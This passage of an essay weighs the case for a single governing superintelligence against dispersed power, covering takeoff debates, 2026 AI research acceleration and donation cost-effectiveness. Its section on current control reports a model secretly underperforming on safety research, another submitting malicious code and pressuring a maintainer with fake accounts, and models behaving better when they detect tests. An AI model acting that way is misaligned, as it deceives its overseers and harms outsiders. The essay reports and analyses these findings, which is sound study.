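A leader could also use a switch when they shouldn't. If any one of nine leaders could shut the project down alone, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of doing so by mistake or out of spite, the project would face a 17% chance of a needless shutdown every year. Requiring two leaders to agree would nearly remove that problem, but it would also make the switches easier to defeat. To keep the machines running, a hostile American government would have to win over or intimidate seven of the other eight leaders instead of all eight.

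Most of the world would have no founding seat. Forethought calls this unjust but thinks the United States would refuse anything more equal. Countries that agreed not to train such models themselves would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of the profits. The January notes also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million voters multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from there to everyone alive multiplies it by less than 100. This comparison doesn't show whether people without a say would be safe. Congolese families would still depend on the goodwill of nine distant governments, as they now depend on that of donors.

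The model for all this is Intelsat, an international organisation that ran communications satellites. Its members began with a temporary agreement, and a permanent one took effect in 1973 after four years of talks. Forethought wants its project to be temporary too, with new terms no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But Intelsat had less and less power to protect, because it faced competition from other satellite systems and then from fibre-optic cables, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes. Its members privatised it in 2001. The AGI project would exist to prevent competition, so the country with the most control over it would have less reason to accept worse terms later.

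Forethought tentatively prefers such a project to a purely American one, to regulated private companies, and to a UN-led project. It is least sure about the comparison with regulated companies, because of the danger of concentrating power.

### One trainer and many sellers

Training the largest models is much more expensive and dangerous than adapting them for hospitals or farms. A central project could therefore do only the training and safety tests, while many companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. Hadshar and Davidson liked this design because customers could still choose between suppliers, and the project would have no sales force, media business or lobbyists of its own.

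The companies could stop one another from overcharging or neglecting customers, but they would have little power over the project, which could cut off any of them or hold back its best model. A rule that Hadshar and Davidson suggested for a different case, in which one company leads the rest, might help here. The leader would have to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of the computing that went into its best one, after allowing for better algorithms. If that measure of computing grew tenfold each year, outsiders would be a year behind. If faster AI research made it grow tenfold each month, they would be only a month behind, but a month might then be long enough for the leader to do something irreversible.

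A related design keeps several projects but makes each get permission from a central body before training a much more capable model. The projects could still expose one another's misconduct, and none could race ahead unsafely without approval. But anyone trying to seize power could do so through the central body, since its officials could favour a friendly company or punish a critical one. The Center for American Progress feared this from the American system of 2026.

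### Many specialised services

Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized the idea of molecular manufacturing, questioned whether a superintelligence needs to be a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a world of "comprehensive AI services", in which people get superhuman help from many systems that each do a limited job. A city that wanted a bridge might have one service propose designs, another test them against floods and a third estimate the cost. Each would deliver its result and stop, without needing long-term goals for the city or the world.

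Services could also improve AI itself. One might suggest new algorithms, another test them and another design chips, so progress could become very fast without any system rewriting its own goals. Drexler argued that people could get everything useful about a self-improving AI this way without building one. The city could reject any design, and could ask a competitor's service to check it for faults. It would also be hard for a service to collude with the others if it had information only about its own task.

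The weak point is that customers may prefer one system that handles everything. A single agent can also do better than a team, as one did in Kim, Gu and colleagues' planning game. By 2026 the leading companies were selling general models that wrote software, did mathematics and carried out long tasks on their own. This is evidence against Drexler's picture of specialised products. It is weaker evidence against his main point, because a general model can still do a limited job, as OpenAI's 10,000 agents did when they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

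But all 10,000 belonged to OpenAI. Dividing intelligence into services limits any one system's goals and knowledge, but a single company could still own every service. Drexler's proposal deals mainly with the danger from AI agents, so it needs separate rules about ownership to deal with the danger from people.

### Making defence easier than attack

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for ways to make concentrated power unnecessary. *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) proposed speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without having to decide who is trustworthy. Switzerland's mountains did this by making the country hard for anyone to invade, and they also helped its small communities govern themselves. Buterin wanted the same effect from secure software, clean indoor air, rapid vaccines and better ways for the public to check claims.

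Suppose, for example, that a released virus would spread from each infected person to three others. If cleaner air prevented half of those infections and quick home tests prevented 40% of the rest, each person would infect an average of 0.9 others (3 × 0.5 × 0.6). The outbreak would shrink without anyone having to monitor every laboratory in the world. With defences like these, a singleton would have less to do, so there would be less reason to risk creating one.

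Buterin also polled his social media followers on whether they would prefer advanced AI to be delayed by ten years or monopolised by a particular group. He ran nine versions, with companies, governments and international bodies as the monopolist, and a majority chose delay every time. People who follow a cryptocurrency founder are unusually suspicious of central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

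Under this plan, people could resist an attacker without gaining power over anyone else. It fails if attack turns out to be much cheaper than defence, as it has been with nuclear weapons. Cleaning a building's air also protects strangers, so owners will spend too little on it, for the same reason that each of the ten countries refused to pay. And good locks and filters might not stop a superintelligence that was trying to get past them.

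In a follow-up in January 2025, Buterin accepted that the defences might not be ready in time. As a last resort, he suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need new approval every week from several international bodies, and each approval would cover all the chips or none. No government could therefore use the system to single out one company, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. But countries would still have to agree to the system, and any that secretly made chips that didn't need approval would gain an enormous lead.

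### Losing power without a coup

Dividing power among many groups does not guarantee that people will keep it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI rebels and nobody stages a coup. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That need will weaken as AI takes over these roles.

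A general strike would have much less power if AI and robots did most of the work. When human workers produce 90% of a country's output, a strike by all of them stops most of the economy, and the government has to listen. If AI and robots produce 95%, the same strike stops only 5%. In some countries that live on oil revenue, rulers already do not need most of their people's work and can more easily ignore them. Scott Alexander had the same fear about a coffee grower who no longer needs pickers.

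Competition would drive the process. A company that kept human managers for every important decision would lose business to faster rivals. A government that protected human jobs might collect less tax and fall behind its neighbours in weapons. Companies made rich by AI could then lobby against rules that would slow them down. Everyone might dislike the result, even if every AI did what its owner asked. The strongest argument against simply spreading AI as widely as possible is that more competitors would mean more pressure on each of them to replace people.

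People could keep power in other ways. Norway is rich in oil and also a democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil. Retired people do no paid work, but they have savings and votes, and governments take great care not to upset them. The public might stay in charge of the AI economy by owning enough of it. But ownership and voting rights depend on courts, police and armies, which might also consist largely of AIs. Good AI advisers could warn people early that they were losing influence, but countries would still need an agreement to slow down together, because any country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

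A singleton could protect people from this kind of competition by setting limits for everyone, such as keeping human judges and voters. Kulveit and his co-authors did not recommend one. A singleton would not restore the bargaining power people had lost, because it would not need their labour, taxes or soldiers either. From its first day in charge, their welfare would depend entirely on its goals.

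## Whether the central project could succeed

Nobody will get the benefits of the single AI unless the central project succeeds. Its staff would have to do five things:

1. Build a superintelligence.
2. Give it the goals they intend, and intend the right ones.
3. Find out whether they have done so before they rely on it.
4. Finish before somebody else's worse system takes over.
5. Get the AI put to use, which could mean persuading a government or a public that doesn't trust them.

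If each step had an 80% chance, the chance of all five would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

The calculation shows that a plan made of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole, but the 33% figure means little because it depends on how many steps the plan is divided into. Splitting each step into two smaller ones, each with an 80% chance, would give 11% for the same project.

The steps also depend on one another. Alignment may be easy or hard, which would affect most of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance that every step is 95% likely or that every step is 65% likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all five rises to about 44%, because the successes tend to come together. Other links lower the chance of success. If an extra year of testing raised the chance of giving the AI the right goals from 60% to 80% but cut the chance of finishing first from 80% to 50%,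 the chance of achieving both would fall from 48% to 40%.

Some steps can also be achieved in more than one way. For example, a project can avoid being overtaken if it works faster or if governments stop its rivals. If every step had an 80% chance of succeeding by one route and, if that failed, a 50% chance by another, each step would have a 90% chance of succeeding and the whole project would have a 59% chance.

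Failures at different steps also have very different consequences. A project that never builds a superintelligence wastes money. If it builds one with the wrong goals, and its staff notice and switch it off, it wastes more money. If they don't notice, the superintelligence could kill everybody. Two projects with the same 33% chance of success could therefore carry very different risks of catastrophe.

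### Success on the first try

The third and fourth steps are hardest if there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the outcome depends mainly on whichever AI first passes some threshold of ability. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky gives humans as an example. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but humans reached language and technology slightly earlier and ended up with all the technology. He thought AI would probably make sharp jumps of this kind.

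One team building a friendly AI could decide the outcome, and Yudkowsky pointed out that raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing the politics of the whole world. But the team would have to succeed on its first try, before anyone else built an AI to a lower standard.

Engineers rarely work that way. SpaceX's first three Falcon 1 rockets failed, and the fourth reached orbit in 2008.

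The lessons developers learn from their many attempts with weaker AIs might not carry over to an AI capable enough to hide its faults. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, as saying that nobody knows when an AI would realise it had a reason to pretend to be less capable in a test, or where the point of no return is.

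Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that his argument would still hold if an AI's rise took two years, rather than the week in his nanotechnology story. Hanson commented that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that people have kept secrets for two years before. Another commenter then asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals.

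### Whether one project could outrun the world

Hanson doubted that any project would pull so far ahead. His debate with Yudkowsky opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, that owns a set of tools for making better tools. It uses each improvement to speed up the next, keeps the important ones to itself, and reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

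The closest real case Hanson knew was the American engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Six years later the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to an audience of a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key insight, but most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

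Hanson then listed things that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be large if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be small if competitors can learn from one another, use the same standards and buy parts from each other. He thought farming and industry had spread much more evenly than the earliest forms of life because information leaked more easily between the people involved.

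Yudkowsky accepted the list, but thought it left out how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself. Engelbart's mouse helped programmers work but did not improve their brains, whereas an AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement.

Yudkowsky (2013) set out three possibilities in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* using *k*, a number from nuclear physics. In a reactor, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. For AI, it would be roughly how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

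- If *k* is below 1, progress fizzles out, because each gain is harder to find than the last.
- If *k* is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually, as economies do. No single AI contributes more than a small share, and people have some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- If *k* is well above 1 and each round is quick, one AI could leave everybody else behind.

The time each round takes matters as much as *k* does. In the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the number every tenth of a second. An AI that needs new chip factories before it can improve would be like the Chicago reactor, and one that can rewrite its own software would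 be more like the faster case. Yudkowsky argued that people should try to work out the returns before developing AI further, though he didn't claim that AI must behave like uranium.

Whether a small lead matters depends on the same question. Suppose one AI starts out 10% less able than the leader. If both improve by the same percentage each year, it will stay 10% behind. But suppose instead that an AI's percentage rate of improvement rises in proportion to its ability, and that the leader starts at 100% a year.

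| Months | Leader's ability | Follower's ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 11 | 12 | 5.1 |
| 11.9 | 120 | 8.4 |

The formula gives the leader infinite ability after 12 months, so it must break down before then. It also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, which Hanson would dispute. But it shows that a race can look close most of the way and still end with one competitor far ahead.

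### The race in 2026

The race has looked close so far. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led its Anthropic rival in mathematics and trailed it slightly in software. These companies look more like what Hanson expected than like UberTool, since they employ many people, sell their products to the public and quickly adopt one another's ideas. But rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and companies also have unreleased ones, such as the system OpenAI used for its mathematics.

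AI is also doing more and more of the research that improves AI, which is the part of Yudkowsky's case that Engelbart's tools never supported. Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from general instructions while a person supervises (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure is for August and was below 1% in February, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude worked at least as a collaborator on more than 90% of the research, but did none of it with full autonomy. The estimate comes from a sample of about 15,000 tasks. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were, so a tendency to overstate Claude's role could affect both stages.

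A model can do much of the work without speeding it up much, so the pace of progress is a better test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to its staff and internal data. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined set of tests. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the tests' difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the extra speed came from AI. It called this guess very uncertain, and the public report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

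Anthropic's staff were adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this increase, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output if the new code was as good as the old. That is a big assumption, since AI can easily write more code than a task needs, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

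If METR's guesses are right, AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9, so AI alone has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times the old rate. This surprised even people who expected fast progress. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

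In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their timelines in November, mainly because of METR's report. They all now expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI in 2027 that it would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a less than 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November.

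The forecasters acknowledge that such a large change suggests their earlier model was badly wrong, and the new one could be too. They tried several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because much of the data comes from one company. Still, they found that they had underestimated the speed of progress, so a project that plans on ten years to solve alignment may not get them.

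None of this yet shows one company pulling far ahead of the others. If Anthropic's rivals had kept to the old pace, Anthropic would have gained almost a year of progress on them, measured at that pace, by the autumn of 2026, and its public models would have been far ahead. They weren't, so its rivals have probably sped up too or learned from what Anthropic did. That fits Hanson's point about leaks. AI Futures expects leaks to continue and thinks China could probably steal the method for training an AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

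The next stage depends largely on how long people stay involved. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code and wants* describes three futures Anthropic considers possible. Progress could stall, which the company thinks unlikely. It could compound while people still choose the direction, or AI could take over its own development completely. These are close to Yudkowsky's three cases.

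Anthropic believes it is on the second path, where people checking the AI's code have become the bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at the same speed as before, the work as a whole could go at most ten times as fast. A company could go faster only by cutting back on human checks, and a project worried about being overtaken would be tempted to do that.

### An AI that everyone believes is Friendly

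People repeatedly asked GiveWell, which recommended the bed nets for Congo, to evaluate the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell would not recommend the institute.

Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and had an argument for its Friendliness that seemed airtight, even after a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. He still put the chance of a disaster at over 90% if the institute then switched the AI on. The argument could contain a mistake or rest on a poor definition of safety. The AI might also have good goals but a faulty picture of the world, which might show only after it had changed a great deal. He argued that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test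 and correct them.

Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90%, but a figure like that could arise if, say, one design in twenty were truly Friendly and the reviewers approved all of those and half of the rest. Out of 1,000 designs, they would approve 50 good ones and 475 bad ones, so about 90% of the approved designs would be bad. A hundred independent reviewers should do much better, but not if they all accepted the same mistaken definition of safety. Karnofsky quoted the computer engineer Wei Dai, who pointed out that this often happens in cryptography, where experts prove a system secure and later find that the proof or the definition was wrong.

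Some readers replied in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1* that a dedicated team might well fail, but that not trying would be worse because somebody would then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI. That is a good answer only if somebody is bound to build a superintelligence anyway. Another reader thought that a bungled attempt at a friendly AI might be worse than no attempt, because an AI with almost the right goals might keep people alive in a world they would hate, which would be worse than being killed by an AI that cared nothing for them.

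Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that testing was not enough to guarantee an AI's values. He proposed designing the AI so that its goals would provably survive a billion changes to itself, whereas Karnofsky distrusted any theory that had not first been tested by experiment. The leading companies have no proof that their models' goals would survive such changes. They train their models, test them and correct the faults they find, which gives them the feedback Karnofsky wanted, but only while the mistakes are small enough to survive.

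### A tool instead of an agent

Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool, as opposed to an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. A superintelligent tool could calculate the best action and explain it without carrying it out, much as Google Maps shows the best route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. People could even use the tool to work out how to build a Friendly AI, which might make most earlier work on the subject unnecessary.

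Yudkowsky replied that such explanations would be much harder to produce than they sound. A true explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue chose a pawn move would be a list of billions of possible sequences of moves. A superintelligence might recommend a DNA sequence that makes a protein to cure cancer, and nobody could tell from reading the sequence whether the protein would fold as promised. If the system's builders told it to prefer plans that people find convincing, it would learn to be convincing. He didn't rule the approach out, but said it would need the same specialists as building a Friendly AI.

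He also doubted that advice was the natural form for software. Cars correct skids without waiting for the driver's approval, and trading programs buy and sell too fast for anyone to approve each order. Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of rivals, but he answered that anyone so reckless would ignore a theory of Friendliness too, so the remedy would be security measures to stop them.

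Events have favoured Yudkowsky on this point. Chatbots started out as something close to Karnofsky's tools, and companies then turned them into agents because agents get more work done. According to 凤凰网's September report, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Nobody could have read and approved that many pieces of advice one by one. An automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 of the decisions before the agent could act. Other software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed the 50 or so most serious to a person.

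Tools still work well where people can easily check the answer, as they can with mathematical proofs. Such a tool could also help a great deal with malaria drugs. It would help much less with the work the single AI is supposed to do by itself, such as running a world authority, and it would not stop anyone else from building an agent.

### How well developers control today's AIs

Two findings from 2026 bear directly on whether a project could give an AI the right goals and know that it had done so.

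OpenAI reported the first in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Its staff had noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles, so they gave it matched coding tasks and varied only the stated purpose. It completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was research to make AI more capable, and about 10% when told it was safety research. It did not disclose that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly failed to detect it. The gap grew during the later stages of training, but the company did not find the exact cause.

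The drop coincided with ethical doubts the model expressed. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right. It was worse that the model hid what it was doing. Many developers share Karnofsky's hope that AI will help solve alignment. If the AI secretly does a third less on that work, they may give up on a good idea because the AI let it fail. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, so the fault is not inevitable, but the later, more capable model had it.

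The second finding comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its safeguards against hacking off, and it says that no harm resulted. In replays of the situation, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not make attacks less frequent. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. A project that judged an AI's goals by its answers about right and wrong would have been badly misled.

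Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same situation. They also said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear when nobody is testing them. If an AI behaves well in 3,000 tests, its true rate of bad behaviour is probably below one in 1,000, but only if it behaves the same way outside tests. Even three million successful tests would add little evidence if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

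Neither result shows how a superintelligence would behave. OpenAI and the institute also found and published these faults, which is how engineers normally make things safer. But the faults involve deception and harm to outsiders, which developers already try hard to train out of their models, and they appeared in some of the year's most capable models.

### Why Yudkowsky changed his mind

*Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* reports that Yudkowsky once put the chance of nanotechnology wiping out humanity at over 70% and wanted to build a Friendly AI quickly to prevent it. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who knew Yudkowsky at the time, remembers him as more excited than frightened. Some supporters thought he might be the only person alive clever enough to solve the problem. Over the years, Yudkowsky came to think it was harder to define "friendly"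 and to make an AI keep its goals as it grew, and he worried more about how easily people fool themselves.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that nobody should build a superintelligence with anything like present methods. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page on their website, argues that developers do not understand what happens inside their AIs, so an AI will not pick up good values just because well-meaning people built it, and it therefore makes no difference who wins the race. Yudkowsky still thinks the first superintelligence will probably decide everything, but he no longer thinks anyone now trying to build it has a real chance of getting it right.

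Wei Dai's *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that MIRI's old plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. A small team could never be sure it had found every hidden flaw, so switching the AI on would be reckless, and never switching it on would make the plan pointless. The plan would also have given a few people power over the world without its consent, and Dai thinks it encouraged others, including the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that nearly all of these problems would face any project, including a large international one, and that listing a plan's faults doesn't settle much unless some other plan is better. He also doubted that MIRI's attempt to build an AI had sped up the race much, as distinct from Yudkowsky's habit of telling everybody how important AI was.

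Goertzel doesn't accept that the first attempt is nearly hopeless. He thinks Yudkowsky and Bostrom show that a terrible outcome is possible, then write as if they had shown it to be likely. He also thinks their arguments apply mainly to AI that pursues a fixed reward as hard as it can. Today's models give this second point some support, because they learn from human writing before they learn from rewards. However, the gap that OpenAI found grew during training on rewards.

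The leading companies believe, or at least act as if they believe, that they can use each AI system to help make the next one safe enough. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who divides people who worry about AI into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who don't want to race at all. Some developers now fall between the two. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* supports its chief executive's call for companies to slow down together, and promises to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The AI Futures writers go further and want an immediate industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think no company is on course to align the automated researcher they expect in 2027.

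Anthropic would use the extra time to find faults in its systems while continuing to build them. That could work if serious faults keep appearing first in models too weak to do lasting damage, as they did in 2026. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this pattern to end at some point, and they expect that nobody will know in advance when.

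## Where to put effort now

Developers may have only a few years to learn how to align a superintelligence, and malaria will go on killing children in the meantime. A donor with $10 million, or a graduate choosing a career, has to decide which problem to help solve without knowing how either will turn out.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, argued in 2013 that creating Friendly AI might be an especially efficient way to do good. The philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested a version of the argument in five steps, without necessarily endorsing it:

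1. Roughly speaking, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop in a better way.
4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. There is therefore a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

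Muehlhauser considered the fourth step the most dubious and the least explored. He listed alternative ways to improve the outcome, such as research on strategy, better technological forecasting and better science in general. MIRI has since effectively abandoned the fourth step. It could still accept the first three, because a campaign to stop the race to superintelligence is also an attempt to improve how machine intelligence develops.

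The first two steps are also open to dispute. In a recorded conversation (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Karnofsky called estimates of the number of future people guesswork and questioned whether creating a life is as good as saving one. He also thought humanity's long-term prospects depended mainly on continuing the progress of the last two centuries, so any disaster big enough to derail it might be about as frightening as extinction. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on something new, such as an AI that improves itself. The speed-up in AI research in 2026 supports Yudkowsky on this point, though it doesn't show that anyone can steer the result.

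*High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that people who think humanity is in great danger should often place less value on reducing any one risk. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction every century forever, it could expect to survive four more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would raise that to only five. The gain would be far larger if a Friendly AI ended the danger for good, so the case for protecting the distant future depends heavily on what the single AI would do once it existed.

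### What $10 million could do

A donor can favour AI work without caring about the distant future. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives average costs of $3,500 to $5,500 per life saved, with vitamin A supplements at the low end and bed nets at the high end. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026) gives a similar overall figure. GiveWell directed $427 million in its 2025 accounting year and expects that money to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000, even though some of the grants had other aims.

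At $5,000 a life, $10 million saves 2,000 lives. About 8 billion people are alive, and

2,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 4,000,000.

Spending the same money on AI work would therefore save as many lives, on average, if it added 1 in 4 million to the chance that everyone now alive survives.

This test looks easy to pass. The figures in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $1.8 billion of charitable spending on AI safety in 2026, though many are estimates and some money is counted twice. That spending would match GiveWell's charities if it cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 22,000. Someone who puts the risk at 10% would only have to believe that the money lowers it to 9.996%.

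But nobody has evidence that the money has even this small effect. Researchers can test nets by giving them to some villages and comparing those villages with others, but they can't test AI work this way because there is no second world to compare with ours. The estimate for AI work has to come from judgement, which can easily be wrong by far more than 1 in 4 million.

AI work could also make things worse. Suppose that $10 million will either cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a million or raise it by the same amount. If the chance that it helps is 60%, the average gain is 1 in 5 million, or 1,600 lives, and the donor should buy nets. The AI work saves more lives on average only if the chance that it helps is above 62.5%. If Wei Dai is right that MIRI's early plans contributed to the race, they have already done harm of this kind. Even good safety research can backfire. *A Simple Model of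 AGI Deployment Risk* points out that selfish developers would accept more risk than is good for humanity, so better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because the developers might release their systems sooner.

The third problem is diminishing returns. If every doubling of spending on AI safety cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, adding $10 million to a field that spends $10 million a year would save 80,000 lives on average. Adding it to a field that spends $1.8 billion a year would save about 640, which is fewer than the nets would save.

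Returns also diminish in global health, but less steeply at present. GiveWell expected so much more money this year that it lowered its bar for grants from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times (*Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). The weakest grant it now accepts does three-quarters as much good per dollar as the weakest it accepted before.

### Preventing a catastrophe or hastening the benefits

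The 1-in-4-million figure applies only to work that helps people survive. Money could instead go towards making the AI arrive sooner, a different goal that sometimes conflicts with the first. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths worldwide at 170,000 a day. If the single AI would prevent all of them, spending $10 million to bring it forward by 17 minutes would save as many lives as spending the money on the nets.

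If the AI industry spends $500 billion a year, a round number for illustration, $10 million covers about ten minutes of its work. Donors would struggle to bring the AI forward by even those ten minutes, because investors already pay for faster AI in the hope of profit. Bringing it forward by a day would also be expected to cause more deaths than it prevented if it raised the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 47,000.

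Muehlhauser's post ranks reducing the risk of extinction well above speeding up development, because faster development might increase that risk. Some projects do both. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably makes the AI safer but also easier to sell, and the extra sales pay for the next model. A donor who wants to improve safety without speeding up development should prefer work that companies have little commercial reason to do, such as testing models for secret loyalties.

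### Acting on very small probabilities

Some people think it is foolish to base a decision on a chance of 1 in 4 million. The standard warning is a story called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if the victim refuses. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can keep raising the number of people until multiplying it by the tiny probability seems to favour paying.

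Karnofsky and Beckstead argued about this in the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010). Beckstead compared work on extinction risks to voting. In some American states, one vote has roughly a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. He admitted that voters act alongside many others, while few people worked on extinction risks at the time. More people work on them now, so that difference is smaller.

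Karnofsky replied that he objected to small probabilities only when he had no idea what they were except that they seemed very low. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. Beckstead answered that people can often be confident that a probability is above some minimum without knowing its exact value, and that ignoring a risk is also a choice. Karnofsky said he could not name any minimum for the Singularity Institute's chance of success, but agreed that someone confident it was above 0.01% should reach a different conclusion.

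He also noticed that most arguments for this kind of charity would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world or the people asking for money. It is useful to check any appeal based on huge stakes for this problem.

A year later he gave a more formal objection in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), arguing that donors should combine any estimate of a project's value with what they already know about similar projects. For example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is probably better than one with three reviews averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence and most restaurants are not perfect.

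Suppose that the values of ordinary projects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If someone estimates a new project's value at *X*, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of *s*, the best guess is

*X* / (1 + *s*²).

If an estimate is 10, the best guess is 5 when the error is 1, but about 0.1 when the error is 10. If the error is as large as the claim, *X*, the best guess is *X* / (1 + *X*²). A claim of 1,000 then gives a best guess of about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number.

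The formula's weak point is its bell curve, on which a project worth 10 is about 10²² times less likely than one worth 0. This practically rules out very good projects before anyone looks at the evidence. The actual effects of projects vary much more than that, as the eradication of smallpox showed. A gentler method is to assume that the reasoning behind an estimate is either right or worthless. If $10 million of AI work might cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, but there is a 99% chance that the reasoning is worthless, the average gain is still 1 in a million, or 8,000 lives. This method assumes that bad reasoning does no harm, which the 60% example put in doubt.

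The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. Responding to *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky agreed that a chance of doing enormous good doesn't rule a project out, but added that it doesn't make the project good either. In a follow-up post, GiveWell suggested that donors require some minimum cost-effectiveness, then give more weight to the strength of the evidence than to the size of the estimate.

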